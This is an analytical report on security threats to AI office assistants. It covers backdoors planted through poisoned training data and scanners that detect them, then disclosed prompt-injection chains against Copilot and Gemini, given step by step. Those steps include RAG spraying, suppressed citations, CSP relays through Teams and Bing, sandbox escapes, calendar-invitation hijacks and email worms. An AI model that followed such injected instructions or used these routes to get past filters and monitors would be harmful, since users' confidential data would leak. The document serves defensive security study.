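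Pallakonda and colleagues then varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data over 161 training runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half the data. Success became common at about 1,000. It again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage, but the number needed was several times Souly and colleagues' 250. Although the two experiments differ too much to compare directly, the higher number is a reason not to apply the 250 figure to data theft.

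The backdoor was better hidden when the training data contained at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. Under that condition, 31 of 36 backdoored models issued the command on no more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority.

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that an attacker can poison a code assistant to write insecure code without using a trigger. The model would write the same flaw for everyone, and programmers could mistake it for an ordinary error. A scanner that searches for triggers would miss this kind of poisoning.

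### Watching what the agent does

Pallakonda and colleagues' main defence ignores the model's insides and checks each tool call before it runs. A small classifier rates the call, and a language model then reads the conversation to decide whether the user's request justified the calls rated most dangerous. They tested this on 10,007 calls:

| Monitor | Hidden uploads caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average delay per call |
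|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

At a false-alarm rate of 1.73%, an organisation whose assistants make 100,000 legitimate calls a day would get about 1,700 false alarms daily. The monitor detected 100% of the hidden uploads, but they all used the same command, so the result shows only that it recognised one attack in many conversations.

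Defenses did far worse in tests by Boisvert and colleagues. Four guardrail models, which screen an agent's inputs or actions, failed to detect or prevent the leaks, as did one method that inspects the model's weights. The kind of action may explain the difference. A command that uploads data to an unknown storage address looks dangerous by itself, but a call to an approved business tool may look wrong only to someone who knows what the user asked for. An office assistant that sends mail and shares files is more like the approved tool.

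Pallakonda and colleagues also sampled from the models at a high "temperature", which makes the choice of each token more random. At the highest setting, the poisoned models issued the hidden command on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests, while models trained only on the clean conversations never issued it. But the researchers detected this by searching for the exact command, which a real defender wouldn't know. Comparing the model's weights with those of a clean model trained by the same recipe also revealed the poisoning, but few customers could obtain that recipe or afford the training. Four standard tests of safety and factual accuracy did not distinguish the poisoned models from the clean ones.

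### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, all at Microsoft, built a scanner that looks for the trigger and requires no prior information about what it is or does. The scanner relies on a poisoned model's tendency to memorise its poisoned examples more strongly than its clean ones.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and records what the model writes next. It repeats this with 510 combinations of settings, and the outputs often include fragments of the poisoned training data. It then searches the outputs for recurring strings, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA. It places candidate strings in front of ordinary questions and measures three effects expected of a real trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the question, the range of likely replies narrows, and those replies move away from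 the normal ones. The scanner flags the model if any of the ten best candidates changes its output by more than a set amount.

In tests on models that repeat a fixed sentence, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%, which would matter to a website that hosts thousands of models. The scanner also found working triggers in five of six models that Microsoft had trained to write insecure code.

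Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the scanner needs the model's files, which is its main practical limit. A company can scan an open model before building an assistant on it, but a Copilot customer who reaches the model only through Microsoft's service has to rely on Microsoft's checks. The scanner also works best when a backdoor triggers a fixed reply, so it may have more difficulty recognising an attack that steals a different file each time.

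Triggers based on meaning are also hard to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that is triggered by obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This result challenges the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, but the test used short outputs and a single setting, so it did not test the whole scanner. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports that other methods recovered meaning-based triggers from toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

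*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a more general objection. Every useful model has countless conditional behaviours, such as replying in Spanish when asked to, and nothing in the mechanism distinguishes the malicious ones. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's aim will therefore raise many false alarms. Microsoft's scanner found most of its targets without being told the trigger, so the post goes too far in claiming that defence is impossible without knowing the attacker's aim. But the objection still partly holds, because the scanner needed a scoring method suited to each type of behaviour, one for fixed replies and another for insecure code.

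### Attacks on deployed assistants

In all of these experiments, the researchers themselves poisoned the models, so the results do not show that anyone has used poisoned training data against a deployed office assistant. Souly and colleagues say that they did not demonstrate a complete attack from a planted document to a finished product.

A lack of public reports would be even weaker evidence against training-data poisoning than it is against attacks by hostile email. Ordinary benchmarks do not detect a successful backdoor, and customers of a hosted assistant cannot examine its weights. If an assistant leaked a file, investigators would probably look first for a hostile email or a permissions error, and might never connect the leak to a document that entered the training data a year earlier.

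Still, the expected number of attacks is probably low for the more ordinary reason that criminals have cheaper options.

### Cost and precision compared with one email

Writing 250 web pages takes little effort, but the attacker must then wait for a developer to collect them, keep them after filtering, train a model on them and put that model into a product. The attacker learns nothing from a failure and cannot quickly change the wording and try again, whereas someone attacking an assistant by email can do so within minutes.

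Email also lets an attacker choose a target much more precisely than a poisoned web page does. The attacker can write to the finance manager and ask for the salary file. Someone who poisons a web page has to choose a behaviour before knowing which company will use the model, what its files are called or which tools the assistant will have. A date trigger like the one in *SilentCall* would activate the backdoor for every user at once, and somebody would probably notice.

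A secret phrase gives finer control, but models sometimes respond to more than the exact phrase. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words could also set off a backdoor. Souly and colleagues' language-switching model, by contrast, rarely responded to similar-looking triggers. Precision seems to depend on the model and its training, which an outsider does not control.

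A secret phrase must also reach the assistant, so the attacker may still have to send an email. Unlike an ordinary injection, that email could contain the phrase but no instruction, leaving an injection classifier with nothing suspicious to detect. A well-funded attacker with access to a data supplier might consider this advantage worth the effort of poisoning the data.

For most other attackers, publishing a tuned model is the more realistic form of this attack. The publisher controls all the training data, doesn't have to rely on poisoned text being collected from the web, and can check that the backdoor works before release. The likely victims are companies that download such a model and connect it to their own mail and files.

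## Reported product flaws that let attackers steal data through an assistant

An attacker can steal a particular company's files without poisoning a model and waiting for the company to adopt it. Between June 2025 and December 2026, the security firms Varonis, Rubrik and Aim Security (since bought by Cato Networks) published at least six reports of ways to steal data through Microsoft's Copilot assistants. Each attack began with an email, a document or a link.

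The reports describe chains of flaws that together let an outsider's text in and confidential data out. They show that a chain worked against a real product on one date, but they give no attack success rate because the finders rarely count failed attempts. All three firms also sell security products. Microsoft's fixes leave little doubt that the main flaws were real, so this commercial interest matters more when judging the firms' wider claims, such as which attack was the first of its kind or how little Microsoft has improved.

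### How the EchoLeak email got in

Aim Labs, the research group at Aim Security, reported a Copilot flaw called EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it in June. In this zero-click attack, the attacker sent an employee one email, which the employee did not have to open. The attack worked only if the employee later used Copilot. When the employee asked it a work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's own data, and the employee's browser sent some of that data to the attacker while displaying the answer.

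Ravia gives the finders' account of the attack, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is an academic case study of it. Both describe the attack as a series of bypassed controls.

The email first had to pass Microsoft's injection classifier. Aim Labs worded the instructions as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioned an AI system. Ordinary business email often asks the reader to send figures or keep something confidential, so a classifier that blocked all such instructions would block much of the company's mail. Ravia blames the weakness partly on a shortage of realistic examples for training classifiers. More examples would help, but some hostile emails would still look like ordinary requests. Rahman and Kim later found much the same weakness in GPT-4o.

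Next, Copilot's search had to return the email. The embedding of an email about one subject is close to those of only a few questions, and an outsider can't know what the employee will ask. So Aim Labs wrote a long email that covered many everyday subjects, including onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions under each. If Copilot's search split the email into chunks, each chunk could match different questions. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying".

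The researchers had considered a subtler method: changing characters at random so that the language model could still read the text but the text's embedding changed. With an OpenAI embedding model, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, lower than the similarity between a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. They could not tune this method to Copilot because they didn't know which embedding model it used. Covering many subjects, unlike using Chang and colleagues' optimised prefixes, did not require knowing the embedding model.

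Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but does not say what share of questions led it to do so. Without that number, nobody can estimate how long an attacker would have waited for an answer containing something worth stealing.

### What the email could reach

The retrieved email contained an instruction for the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its input. Microsoft's permission check did not prevent this because the employee was allowed to read both the email and the data.

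According to Ravia, the context could include the whole chat history, anything Copilot had fetched through Microsoft Graph, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. This is only part of what the employee could open. An attacker might have obtained salaries if a finance manager had asked about a salary file, but only a name if the manager had asked about the canteen menu in a new chat.

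Copilot normally shows its sources, so the employee might have noticed a stranger's email among them. In the email, the attacker asked the "recipient" never to refer to it, citing compliance, and Copilot left it out. RoyChowdhury and colleagues had suppressed a citation in much the same way in 2024.

### How the data got out

Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation marks to produce headings, links and images. Each link or image has a web address, and the part after the server's name can be almost any text, including a salary. The server's owner can read that text in the log of incoming requests, even if the server has no page or picture at that address.

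Microsoft had anticipated this, so Copilot removed links to outside sites from an answer before the user could click them. But Markdown has more than one way of writing a link, and the filter missed some of them. An attacker could already use this flaw to steal data if the user clicked the link. Aim Labs then wrote image links in a form the filter missed. Browsers fetch images automatically, so the attack no longer needed a click.

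The link filter failed because of an ordinary programming mistake. Microsoft could fix it fully by making the filter interpret Markdown exactly as the display does. There was no equivalent fix for the model following instructions in the email.

### Why the list of permitted sites did not help

A content security policy also helped keep data from leaving Copilot. This policy is a list that a website sends to the browser, naming the places from which its pages may load images, scripts and other material. The browser blocks any request that the list does not cover. The attacker's server was not on Copilot's list, so the browser would not fetch an image from it.

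The list for images, which Ravia reproduces, had 29 distinct entries, including 11 wildcards that admit every address under a domain. SharePoint, Teams and Bing were on the list. Aim Labs searched these services for one that would fetch an outside address on request. It first found a SharePoint function, but this worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. It then found a Teams function that required no action from the employee.

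The Teams function acted as a relay. The browser asked Teams for an image, and the request contained the attacker's address with the stolen data attached. Teams then contacted the attacker's server itself:

| Request | Sender | Recipient | Effect of the content security policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image fetched directly | Employee's browser | Attacker's server | Blocks it |
| Image fetched through the relay | Employee's browser | Teams | Allows it |
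| The relay's own request | Teams | Attacker's server | None, because no browser is involved |

A content security policy controls which servers a browser can contact, but not what those servers do next. If one permitted service forwards requests to any address, an attacker can use it to send data to servers that are not on the policy's list. Microsoft's list included 11 wildcards, so ruling this out would have required Microsoft to check every function of every service under those domains.

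Security engineers call this kind of weakness server-side request forgery, because an outsider causes a server to send a request that the outsider could not send directly. It is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, since Teams had permission to contact outside servers and an attacker without that permission exploited it. EchoLeak misused two deputies, Copilot to collect the data and Teams to deliver it.

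Ravia names four safeguards that the EchoLeak chain defeated: the injection classifier, link removal, the content security policy and source citation. Aim Labs could study each control separately and keep whatever got past it, and a link filter that misses one notation will miss it every time. The chance of success was therefore not the one in 10,000 expected from four independent controls that each stop 90% of attacks.

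### Four months to a fix

Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* dates Microsoft's first repairs to April 2025 and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers and published an advisory on 11 June. For about four months after the report, customers had an assistant with a known way for attackers to get in and take data out, and Ravia believes that no administrator setting could have closed it. The paper's timeline relies largely on Aim Labs' publications, so it does not independently confirm their dates.

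Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers, according to Ravia. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) also reported no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft was best placed to check because any stolen data would have passed through its Teams service, but outsiders cannot verify its conclusion.

Aim Labs called EchoLeak the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application, and news outlets repeated the claim. Willison instead described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, in which an assistant puts private data into the address of a link. Ravia in effect replies that earlier attacks required the user to point the assistant at the hostile content, or severely limited what an attacker could take. The difference matters because an employee can avoid summarising a suspicious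 document but can't stop a search from returning an unread email. Whether EchoLeak was the first is harder to establish, because the comparison covers only published attacks.

### ReLeak's three exits

The same researchers, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more zero-click chains against Microsoft 365 Copilot on 3 December 2026, under the name ReLeak. They had used AI agents to write hostile prompts and test them on Copilot, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Each chain began with an email, as EchoLeak had, and Microsoft's injection classifier failed to stop any of them. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot did not carry out direct instructions but could be made to follow ones that looked like legitimate requests. The EchoLeak email's wording had exploited much the same weakness more than a year earlier.

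The chains differed in how they sent data to the attacker. In one, Copilot put confidential information into the address of an image. When the browser loaded the image, Bing fetched it and passed the information to the attacker's server. EchoLeak used the same method, but through Teams instead of Bing. Bing was already on the list of permitted sites that Ravia published in 2025.

Another chain used Copilot's ability to create documents. The email made Copilot create a file containing a web address with the stolen data in it, then save the file to the user's online storage. Microsoft's background services later processed the file and contacted the address, which sent the data to the attacker. The researchers made this work with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The user didn't have to open the file. The data could leave after the chat had ended, so closing Copilot after noticing something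 odd might not have stopped the theft.

The remaining way to get data out was through Copilot's code interpreter, which runs short Python programs for tasks such as analysing a spreadsheet. It runs them in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to prevent a program from affecting anything outside. According to Punto Informatico, Microsoft stated in its documentation that the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic, yet the researchers' program sent data straight to an outside server. Rubrik had reported another escape from Copilot's sandbox in August. That attack began with a malicious document, according to Lahav (2026) in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*.

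Reddy and Gujral had recommended strict content security policies among their remedies for EchoLeak. A stricter policy could have blocked the image relayed through Bing, but not the requests involving generated documents or the sandbox, because Microsoft's servers made those without a browser. To prevent such requests, Microsoft has to limit what each service may contact and add new limits whenever Copilot gains a function.

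Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the sandbox flaw on 17 September, the document flaw on 11 November and the Bing image flaw on 15 November. Attackers could get data out through any one of them, so customers remained exposed for about eight weeks after the sandbox fix. Cato knew of no affected customers and did not demonstrate all three flaws in a single attack.

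Cato concluded that Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. The repeated failure to stop plausible-sounding requests and the return of an image relay support that view. But the three chains are weak evidence of how much harder Copilot had become to attack, because the researchers automated their search, which can find flaws that a manual search would miss even in an improved product. A fairer measure would be the effort needed to find a working chain in each year, which nobody has published.

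### Attacks that begin with a link

Varonis found two attacks, Reprompt and SearchLeak, that need one click from the victim. In both, the link's address contains a question, and Copilot runs it as if the user had typed it. The attacker doesn't need Copilot's search to retrieve a hostile email, and a model that reliably ignored instructions in emails would still follow the question in the link. The product has to prevent this kind of attack by refusing to run a question from a link until the user has seen and approved it.

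Microsoft had fixed the flaw behind Reprompt, an attack on its Copilot assistant, by mid-January 2026, according to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026). Researchers used it to obtain the target's name, location and details of events from the Copilot chat history. Ars Technica mentions no theft of company files. The attack bypassed companies' endpoint security software, which watches for threats on users' computers, and continued after the user closed the chat.

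The attack could continue because the link contained only the opening instruction. Varonis explains in an article on the Cloud Security Alliance website that the attacker's server then sent further instructions based on Copilot's earlier replies. A security team that examined the link would therefore not have learned what the attacker was after. This is the command-and-control stage in Brodt and colleagues' kill chain, and it lets an attacker start with a general question and follow up on whatever looks valuable.

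SearchLeak is closer to the theft of company data. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a user's mail, calendar and files. A link carried instructions for Copilot to search for specific data and put the result in an image request. Copilot normally makes any HTML (the code that browsers turn into web pages) in its answers harmless before the browser can act on it. Hardwareluxx's *Microsoft 365* describes a short gap, while Copilot was still writing the answer, when this protection was not yet active. The browser could send the image request during that gap. Engineers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first.

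The content security policy still blocked direct contact with the attacker's server, so Varonis sent the request through Bing. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak in early June 2026. By 20 August, Cato had reported its own route through Bing. The two attacks may have used different Bing functions, but the June fix evidently did not stop Bing from relaying Copilot's images.

An attack that requires a click is less dangerous in one respect, because the victim can decline. But according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026), anti-phishing tools were unlikely to flag the SearchLeak link because it pointed to a genuine microsoft.com address. Checking where the link led would not have helped users either.

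The click also let a SearchLeak attacker choose both the search and roughly when it ran, whereas an EchoLeak attacker had to wait for the user to ask a question and take whatever data it brought into the context. Taler (2026), writing for Varonis in *SearchLeak*, lists emails, meeting details and multi-factor authentication codes among the data an attacker could steal. Such codes usually expire within minutes, so an attack that depends on when the user asks the right question would be a poor way to steal them.

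### The chains side by side

The ReLeak flaws have separate rows because each leaks data by its own route and has its own fix. CoSnitch, another Varonis finding, is not in the table because it depends partly on poisoning Copilot's memory.

| Flaw | Entry | Clicks | Exit | Reported to Microsoft | Fixed | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | Email | None | Image relayed by Teams | January 2025 | May 2025 | 9.3 |
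| Reprompt | Link | One | Exchanges with the attacker's server | Before mid-January 2026 | By mid-January 2026 | Not reported |
| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | Link | One | Image relayed by Bing | Before June 2026 | Early June 2026 | 6.5 or 7.5 |
| ReLeak, image (CVE-2026-124115) | Email | None | Image relayed by Bing | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | Not public at disclosure |
| ReLeak, documents (CVE-2026-124132) | Email | None | Generated file opened by background services | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | Not public at disclosure |
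| ReLeak, sandbox (CVE-2026-78501) | Email | None | Program run in the code sandbox | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 8.6 |

For every flaw in the table except Reprompt, Microsoft's own servers sent the request that reached the attacker. A company monitoring traffic leaving its network would have seen employees' computers contacting Microsoft as usual. Blocking the attacker's address at the company's firewall would have had no effect. Evidence of a theft would have been mainly in Microsoft's records, or in Copilot's logs if the company kept them and knew what to look for.

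All six rows concern Microsoft, but that doesn't show that other vendors' assistants are safer. Researchers have good reason to concentrate on Copilot because it is widely used and connected to valuable data. Willison's dozen earlier cases came from a range of products. A product with no published flaws may have strong controls or may have attracted little attention from researchers.

### One flaw, several severity ratings

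Microsoft labelled SearchLeak "critical" but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5 (medium), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Critical CVSS scores start at 9.0. Microsoft's label can differ from its CVSS score because the company assigns the label separately, on its own severity scale, where "critical" is the top grade. TechRadar reported that Microsoft had rated the flaw "10/10 critical", which matches neither score and probably comes from reading the label as a number.

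The severity of the ReLeak sandbox flaw is similarly ambiguous. Infosecurity Magazine calls it high and *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) calls it critical, though both give a score of 8.6. They may be quoting different scales.

The gap between SearchLeak's two scores could come from a single judgement. In version 3.1 of CVSS, a scorer answers a fixed set of questions about how an attacker reaches a flaw and what damage follows, and a formula converts the answers into a number. Take a flaw that anyone can exploit over the internet without special conditions or an account, and that exposes a great deal of data but does no other damage. The formula has two parts:

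impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × U

U is 0.85 if the attack needs no action from the victim and 0.62 if it needs one, such as a click. Exploitability is then 3.89 or 2.84. Adding the impact and rounding up to one decimal place gives a score of 7.5 if no action is needed and 6.5 if one is.

These are the two published scores, but other answers can produce the same numbers, so the disagreement may not have been about the click. If it was, Microsoft's 6.5 is the better score, because SearchLeak needed a click.

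For assistants, the CVSS score depends even more on whether the scorer judges that the damage extends beyond the component that contains the flaw. If it does, the formula changes, and the same theft without a click scores 8.6 instead of 7.5. Adding a small amount of data tampering raises the score to 9.3, which is EchoLeak's score. Copilot contains the flaw, but the stolen data belongs to the mailbox and the file store, which Copilot has permission to read. Scorers could reasonably treat these as one system or several, and that choice changes the score for the same attack by more than a point.

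None of these scores measures how often an attack would succeed. EchoLeak's 9.3 reflects how little the attacker needed and how much a successful attack could expose, but not how often Copilot would have retrieved the email and followed its instructions. Administrators usually use CVSS scores to decide which patches to install first, but they had nothing to install for EchoLeak and ReLeak because Microsoft fixed both on its own servers.

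## Reported product flaws that made an assistant act for an attacker or mislead its user

To steal a file, an attacker has to get it out of the company, which is why EchoLeak and ReLeak depended on relays and a sandbox escape. An attacker doesn't need to send data out to delete an appointment or show a user a false warning, because the assistant deletes the appointment or displays the warning itself.

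### Calendar invitations that steered Gemini

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) hijacked Google's Gemini assistants by putting hostile text in meeting invitations, emails and shared documents. They tested Gemini on the web, Gemini's mobile app and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant, and attacked only their own accounts. In most of the tests, the hostile text was the title of a Google Calendar invitation.

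In Gemini, a model called the orchestrator plans the task and calls on specialised agents for the calendar, Gmail, smart-home devices and the phone. Google had tried to isolate the agents by letting only the orchestrator start them and by keeping each agent's working context private. But every agent has to return its result to the orchestrator. When the user asked about the week's events, the calendar agent returned their titles, including the attacker's hostile text, to the orchestrator, which could start all the other agents.

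The text instructed the orchestrator to wait for the user's next routine reply, such as a thank-you, before acting. Nassi and colleagues call this delayed invocation. A check for suspicious actions only in the turn when outside text arrived would have missed it.

The attacker needed the victim's email address and a calendar that accepted the invitation. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds, and Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default setting. Google warns that limiting invitations to known senders may reveal to other senders that they are not in the user's contacts, which could discourage people from choosing that setting. It also would not stop an attacker the victim knows, such as a spouse, a manager or a former friend.

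The attack also depended on the user asking Gemini about the calendar, so activation was likely but not guaranteed, as Brodt and colleagues note. Nassi and colleagues call it a "1/2-click" attack because people check their meetings several times a day. It counts as zero-click if asking about meetings and saying thank you are ordinary use.

### What each permission added

The researchers used much the same kind of invitation throughout, so the differences in damage came mostly from what Gemini was allowed to do:

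| Permission | What the attack did with it | Researchers' risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar and answer | Read out abuse and a false diagnosis | High |
| | Recommended a crowdfunding project, with a link | Medium |
| Change the calendar | Deleted a random event, or added events | Medium |
| Control smart-home devices | Opened the windows | Critical |
| | Switched on the boiler or the lights | High |
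| Open apps and web addresses on an Android phone | Joined a Zoom call and streamed video of the user | Critical |
| | Sent an email's subject line to an outside server | Critical |
| | Sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server | Very high |
| | Located the phone from its internet address | High |
| | Started downloading a file | Medium |

Gemini's permission to open other apps on the phone was the most useful to an attacker. It let Gemini pass data to a web browser and switch on a camera through Zoom. These attacks worked only on Android, where the operating system granted this permission. A company that reviewed only what Gemini could do inside Gmail and Calendar would have missed them.

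Nassi and colleagues list 14 scenarios but ran only 11. Because Gemini had already displayed a link of their choice, they inferred that phishing would work. They relied on another researcher's earlier demonstration for the scenario in which disinformation is planted in Gemini's memory. They argued that the last scenario, a worm, was possible but did not build one.

### How much the risk ratings mean

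The researchers adapted a risk method from car security. They rated each threat's impact by the worst of four kinds of harm (financial, operational, safety and privacy), then combined it with a likelihood score. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where higher means easier for the attacker. For most of the attacks, the scores described in the text are:

| Factor | Before defences | With the researchers' proposed defences |
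|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 1 (a cluster of graphics processors) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 1 (an AI specialist) |
| When the attack can run | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (the victim's email address) | 0 (how the defences work) |
| Preparation | 3 (under a day) | 0 (several months) |
| User's part | 2 (a frequent request) | 2 (a frequent request) |
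| Average | 2.5, "very likely" | 1.17, "unlikely" |

The likelihood score, like a CVSS score, leaves out how often the model would follow the hostile text, so "very likely" does not mean most attempts would succeed. The videos show each tested attack working at least once, but they do not give a success rate.

The paper's headline finding is that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk. Ten of the 14 threats it lists are in that range, which is 71%. The difference is trivial, but both percentages depend on which outcomes the researchers listed and how they divided them. For example, counting the lights and the boiler as one threat would change the result.

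The scores in the right-hand column are estimates too. Nassi and colleagues assumed, without testing, that getting past the defences would take an AI specialist, expensive hardware and months of work. Aim Labs had got past Microsoft's injection classifier by wording its email as an ordinary business request. The average score is also just below 1.2, the boundary for "unlikely". Raising any one of the six scores by a point would bring the average to 1.33 and move the threats with critical impact from medium risk back to high.

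Nassi and colleagues reported the flaws to Google on 22 February 2025. Google responded with more confirmation prompts for sensitive actions, stricter handling of suspicious links, and classifiers to detect injected instructions. Google says that it tested these defences against the original attacks and many variations, and that it deployed them before the paper appeared. The researchers estimated the remaining risk under a different set of defences, including stronger isolation between agents and a comparison of Gemini's behaviour with and without the outside data, so their estimate does not measure how well Google's fix works.

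The attack techniques had worked on products that the public was using. Google called them "theoretical" in its statement, which is accurate only in that nobody had reported a real victim.

### A private meeting copied into a new event

On 19 January 2026, the security company Miggo described another attack on Gemini through Google Calendar. Google had already fixed the flaw by then, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). The attacker put plainly worded instructions in an invitation's description. They took effect when the user asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether the user was free on a certain day. Gemini then summarised the user's meetings, including private ones, and wrote the summary into a new calendar event, as TechRepublic's *Google Gemini Flaw Let Attackers Access Private Calendar Data*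 explains.

Writing a calendar event can send data to someone else, because anyone invited to the event or allowed to view its details can read it. In Nassi and colleagues' tests, permission to change the calendar had allowed only a nuisance that they rated a medium risk. Miggo's attack used the same permission to leak confidential data, without a web browser or an outside server. Stricter link handling would not have prevented the leak, because the data did not have to appear in a link.

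Google's new confirmation prompts, meant to cover risky operations on Workspace data, evidently did not stop the attack either. According to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, the attack created events without user interaction. Creating an event may have looked too routine to need approval, but whether it is routine depends on the event's contents, which a rule that classifies actions by name does not check.

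Marking a meeting as private did not protect it, because that setting hides the details from other people and Gemini was acting for the calendar's owner. The details leaked when Gemini put them in a new event without that restriction. Under the information-flow rule, the new event would have been as restricted as the most private meeting in the summary, and ordinary software could have blocked anyone else from seeing it.

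### Messages to oneself in Copilot Cowork

Microsoft required approval for sensitive actions in Copilot Cowork, its assistant for multi-step tasks, except when Cowork sent emails or Teams messages to its own user. The security firm PromptArmor showed in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* how an attacker could use that exception to steal files.

The attack began with a poisoned skill, a file of instructions that Cowork loads for a particular kind of task. The skill made Cowork send its user a message containing an image hosted on an outside server. When the user opened the message in Outlook or Teams, the app requested the image, and the request could carry data to the attacker. EchoLeak had also used an image request, but its image was in Copilot's answer. In this attack, the image was loaded by a separate app with its own rules about what to load.

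An image address cannot hold a large spreadsheet. It doesn't have to, because OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create download links that work without a further sign-in. As Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, explains, an injection could leak such a link, and the attacker could then download the file directly. The attack combined several permissions:

| Permission | Why it seems safe alone | What it added to the attack |
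|---|---|---|
| Read the user's files | The user can read them anyway | Something worth stealing |
| Create download links | People share files this way every day | Whole files instead of short pieces of text |
| Message the user without approval | The user is the only recipient | Delivery to an app that loads outside images |

Microsoft made the exception on the assumption that a message reaches only its named recipients, but Outlook and Teams could contact outside servers when displaying Cowork's messages.

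PromptArmor reports a high success rate against leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7. Getting a hostile skill into someone's Cowork is harder than sending them an invitation, because the user or someone with access to their files has to put it there. PromptArmor says in its guide for administrators that Cowork loads custom skills from the user's OneDrive, and that the risk depends mainly on what data Cowork can reach and what actions it can take.

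### Manus and a warning that came too late

Manus is an AI agent that is not built into office software, but users can connect it to Gmail and other services. A Gmail connection exposes it to emails from strangers, just as built-in email assistants are exposed. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes an October 2026 report on tests of Manus by Salt Labs, a security research group.

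Salt Labs first sent an email with a hidden instruction. Manus identified the instruction as malicious and told the user, but the researchers believed it had already begun to follow the email when a safety mechanism interrupted it. The protection therefore depended on the mechanism detecting the danger in time.

They next disguised a small program with an obscure encoding. While checking for dangerous content, Manus tried to decode the text, but its decoding method ran the program on the server where the agent worked. Manus warned the user only after the program had run.

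Permission to run code created a different kind of risk from Gemini's permissions, because a program can do anything its environment allows, whereas a calendar tool can do only what its designers provided for. An attacker's potential gain therefore depended on the environment, including whether it held credentials for the user's Gmail. Salt Labs' program performed only a basic, harmless operation, which showed that an email could cause code to run but not that it could empty a mailbox. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works.

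### Worms that spread by email

An assistant that both reads and sends mail could pass an injection on to other people. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated this in 2024 with a research worm, Morris II. Nassi and colleagues write that the hostile text moved between AI applications. Each recipient's assistant sent the next copy, so the attacker did not have to write to every victim.

Whether such a worm keeps spreading depends on the average number of new assistants that each hijacked assistant infects. If a hijacked assistant's mail goes to m people, a share r of them have an assistant that reads it, and that assistant passes the text on with probability s, then the average is

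R = m × r × s.

The worm grows while R is above 1 and dies out when R is below 1. In Chang and colleagues' test on the Enron mailbox, GPT-4o copied the attack into an outgoing email 18% of the time. At that rate (s = 0.18), each email would have to reach at least six people for the worm to grow if every recipient had a vulnerable assistant, or at least 56 if only one in ten did. The real threshold would be higher because coworkers share many contacts, so some copies would reach people whose assistants already had the text.

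Given these numbers, permission to write to many people at once is more dangerous than permission to answer one person. An assistant that can only reply to a sender has m = 1, so it can't sustain a worm by itself, whatever the other two values are.

The worm that Nassi and colleagues proposed in 2025 would not need permission to send mail. Gemini would pass the user's email contacts to the attacker's server by opening a web address, and the server would send the next round of hostile emails. This removes the limit on m but loses an advantage of Morris II, because the new emails would come from the attacker instead of a colleague's account, and spam filters would be more likely to stop them.

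### False warnings in a summary

An assistant without any of these permissions can still do damage by telling its user something false. On 10 July 2025, Mozilla's AI bug bounty programme, 0din, published an attack on Gemini's email summaries by the researcher Marco Figueroa. The attacker hid an instruction in an email in white text of size zero. According to IT Brew (2025), the instruction was also written to look as if it came from an administrator, which led Gemini to prioritise it.

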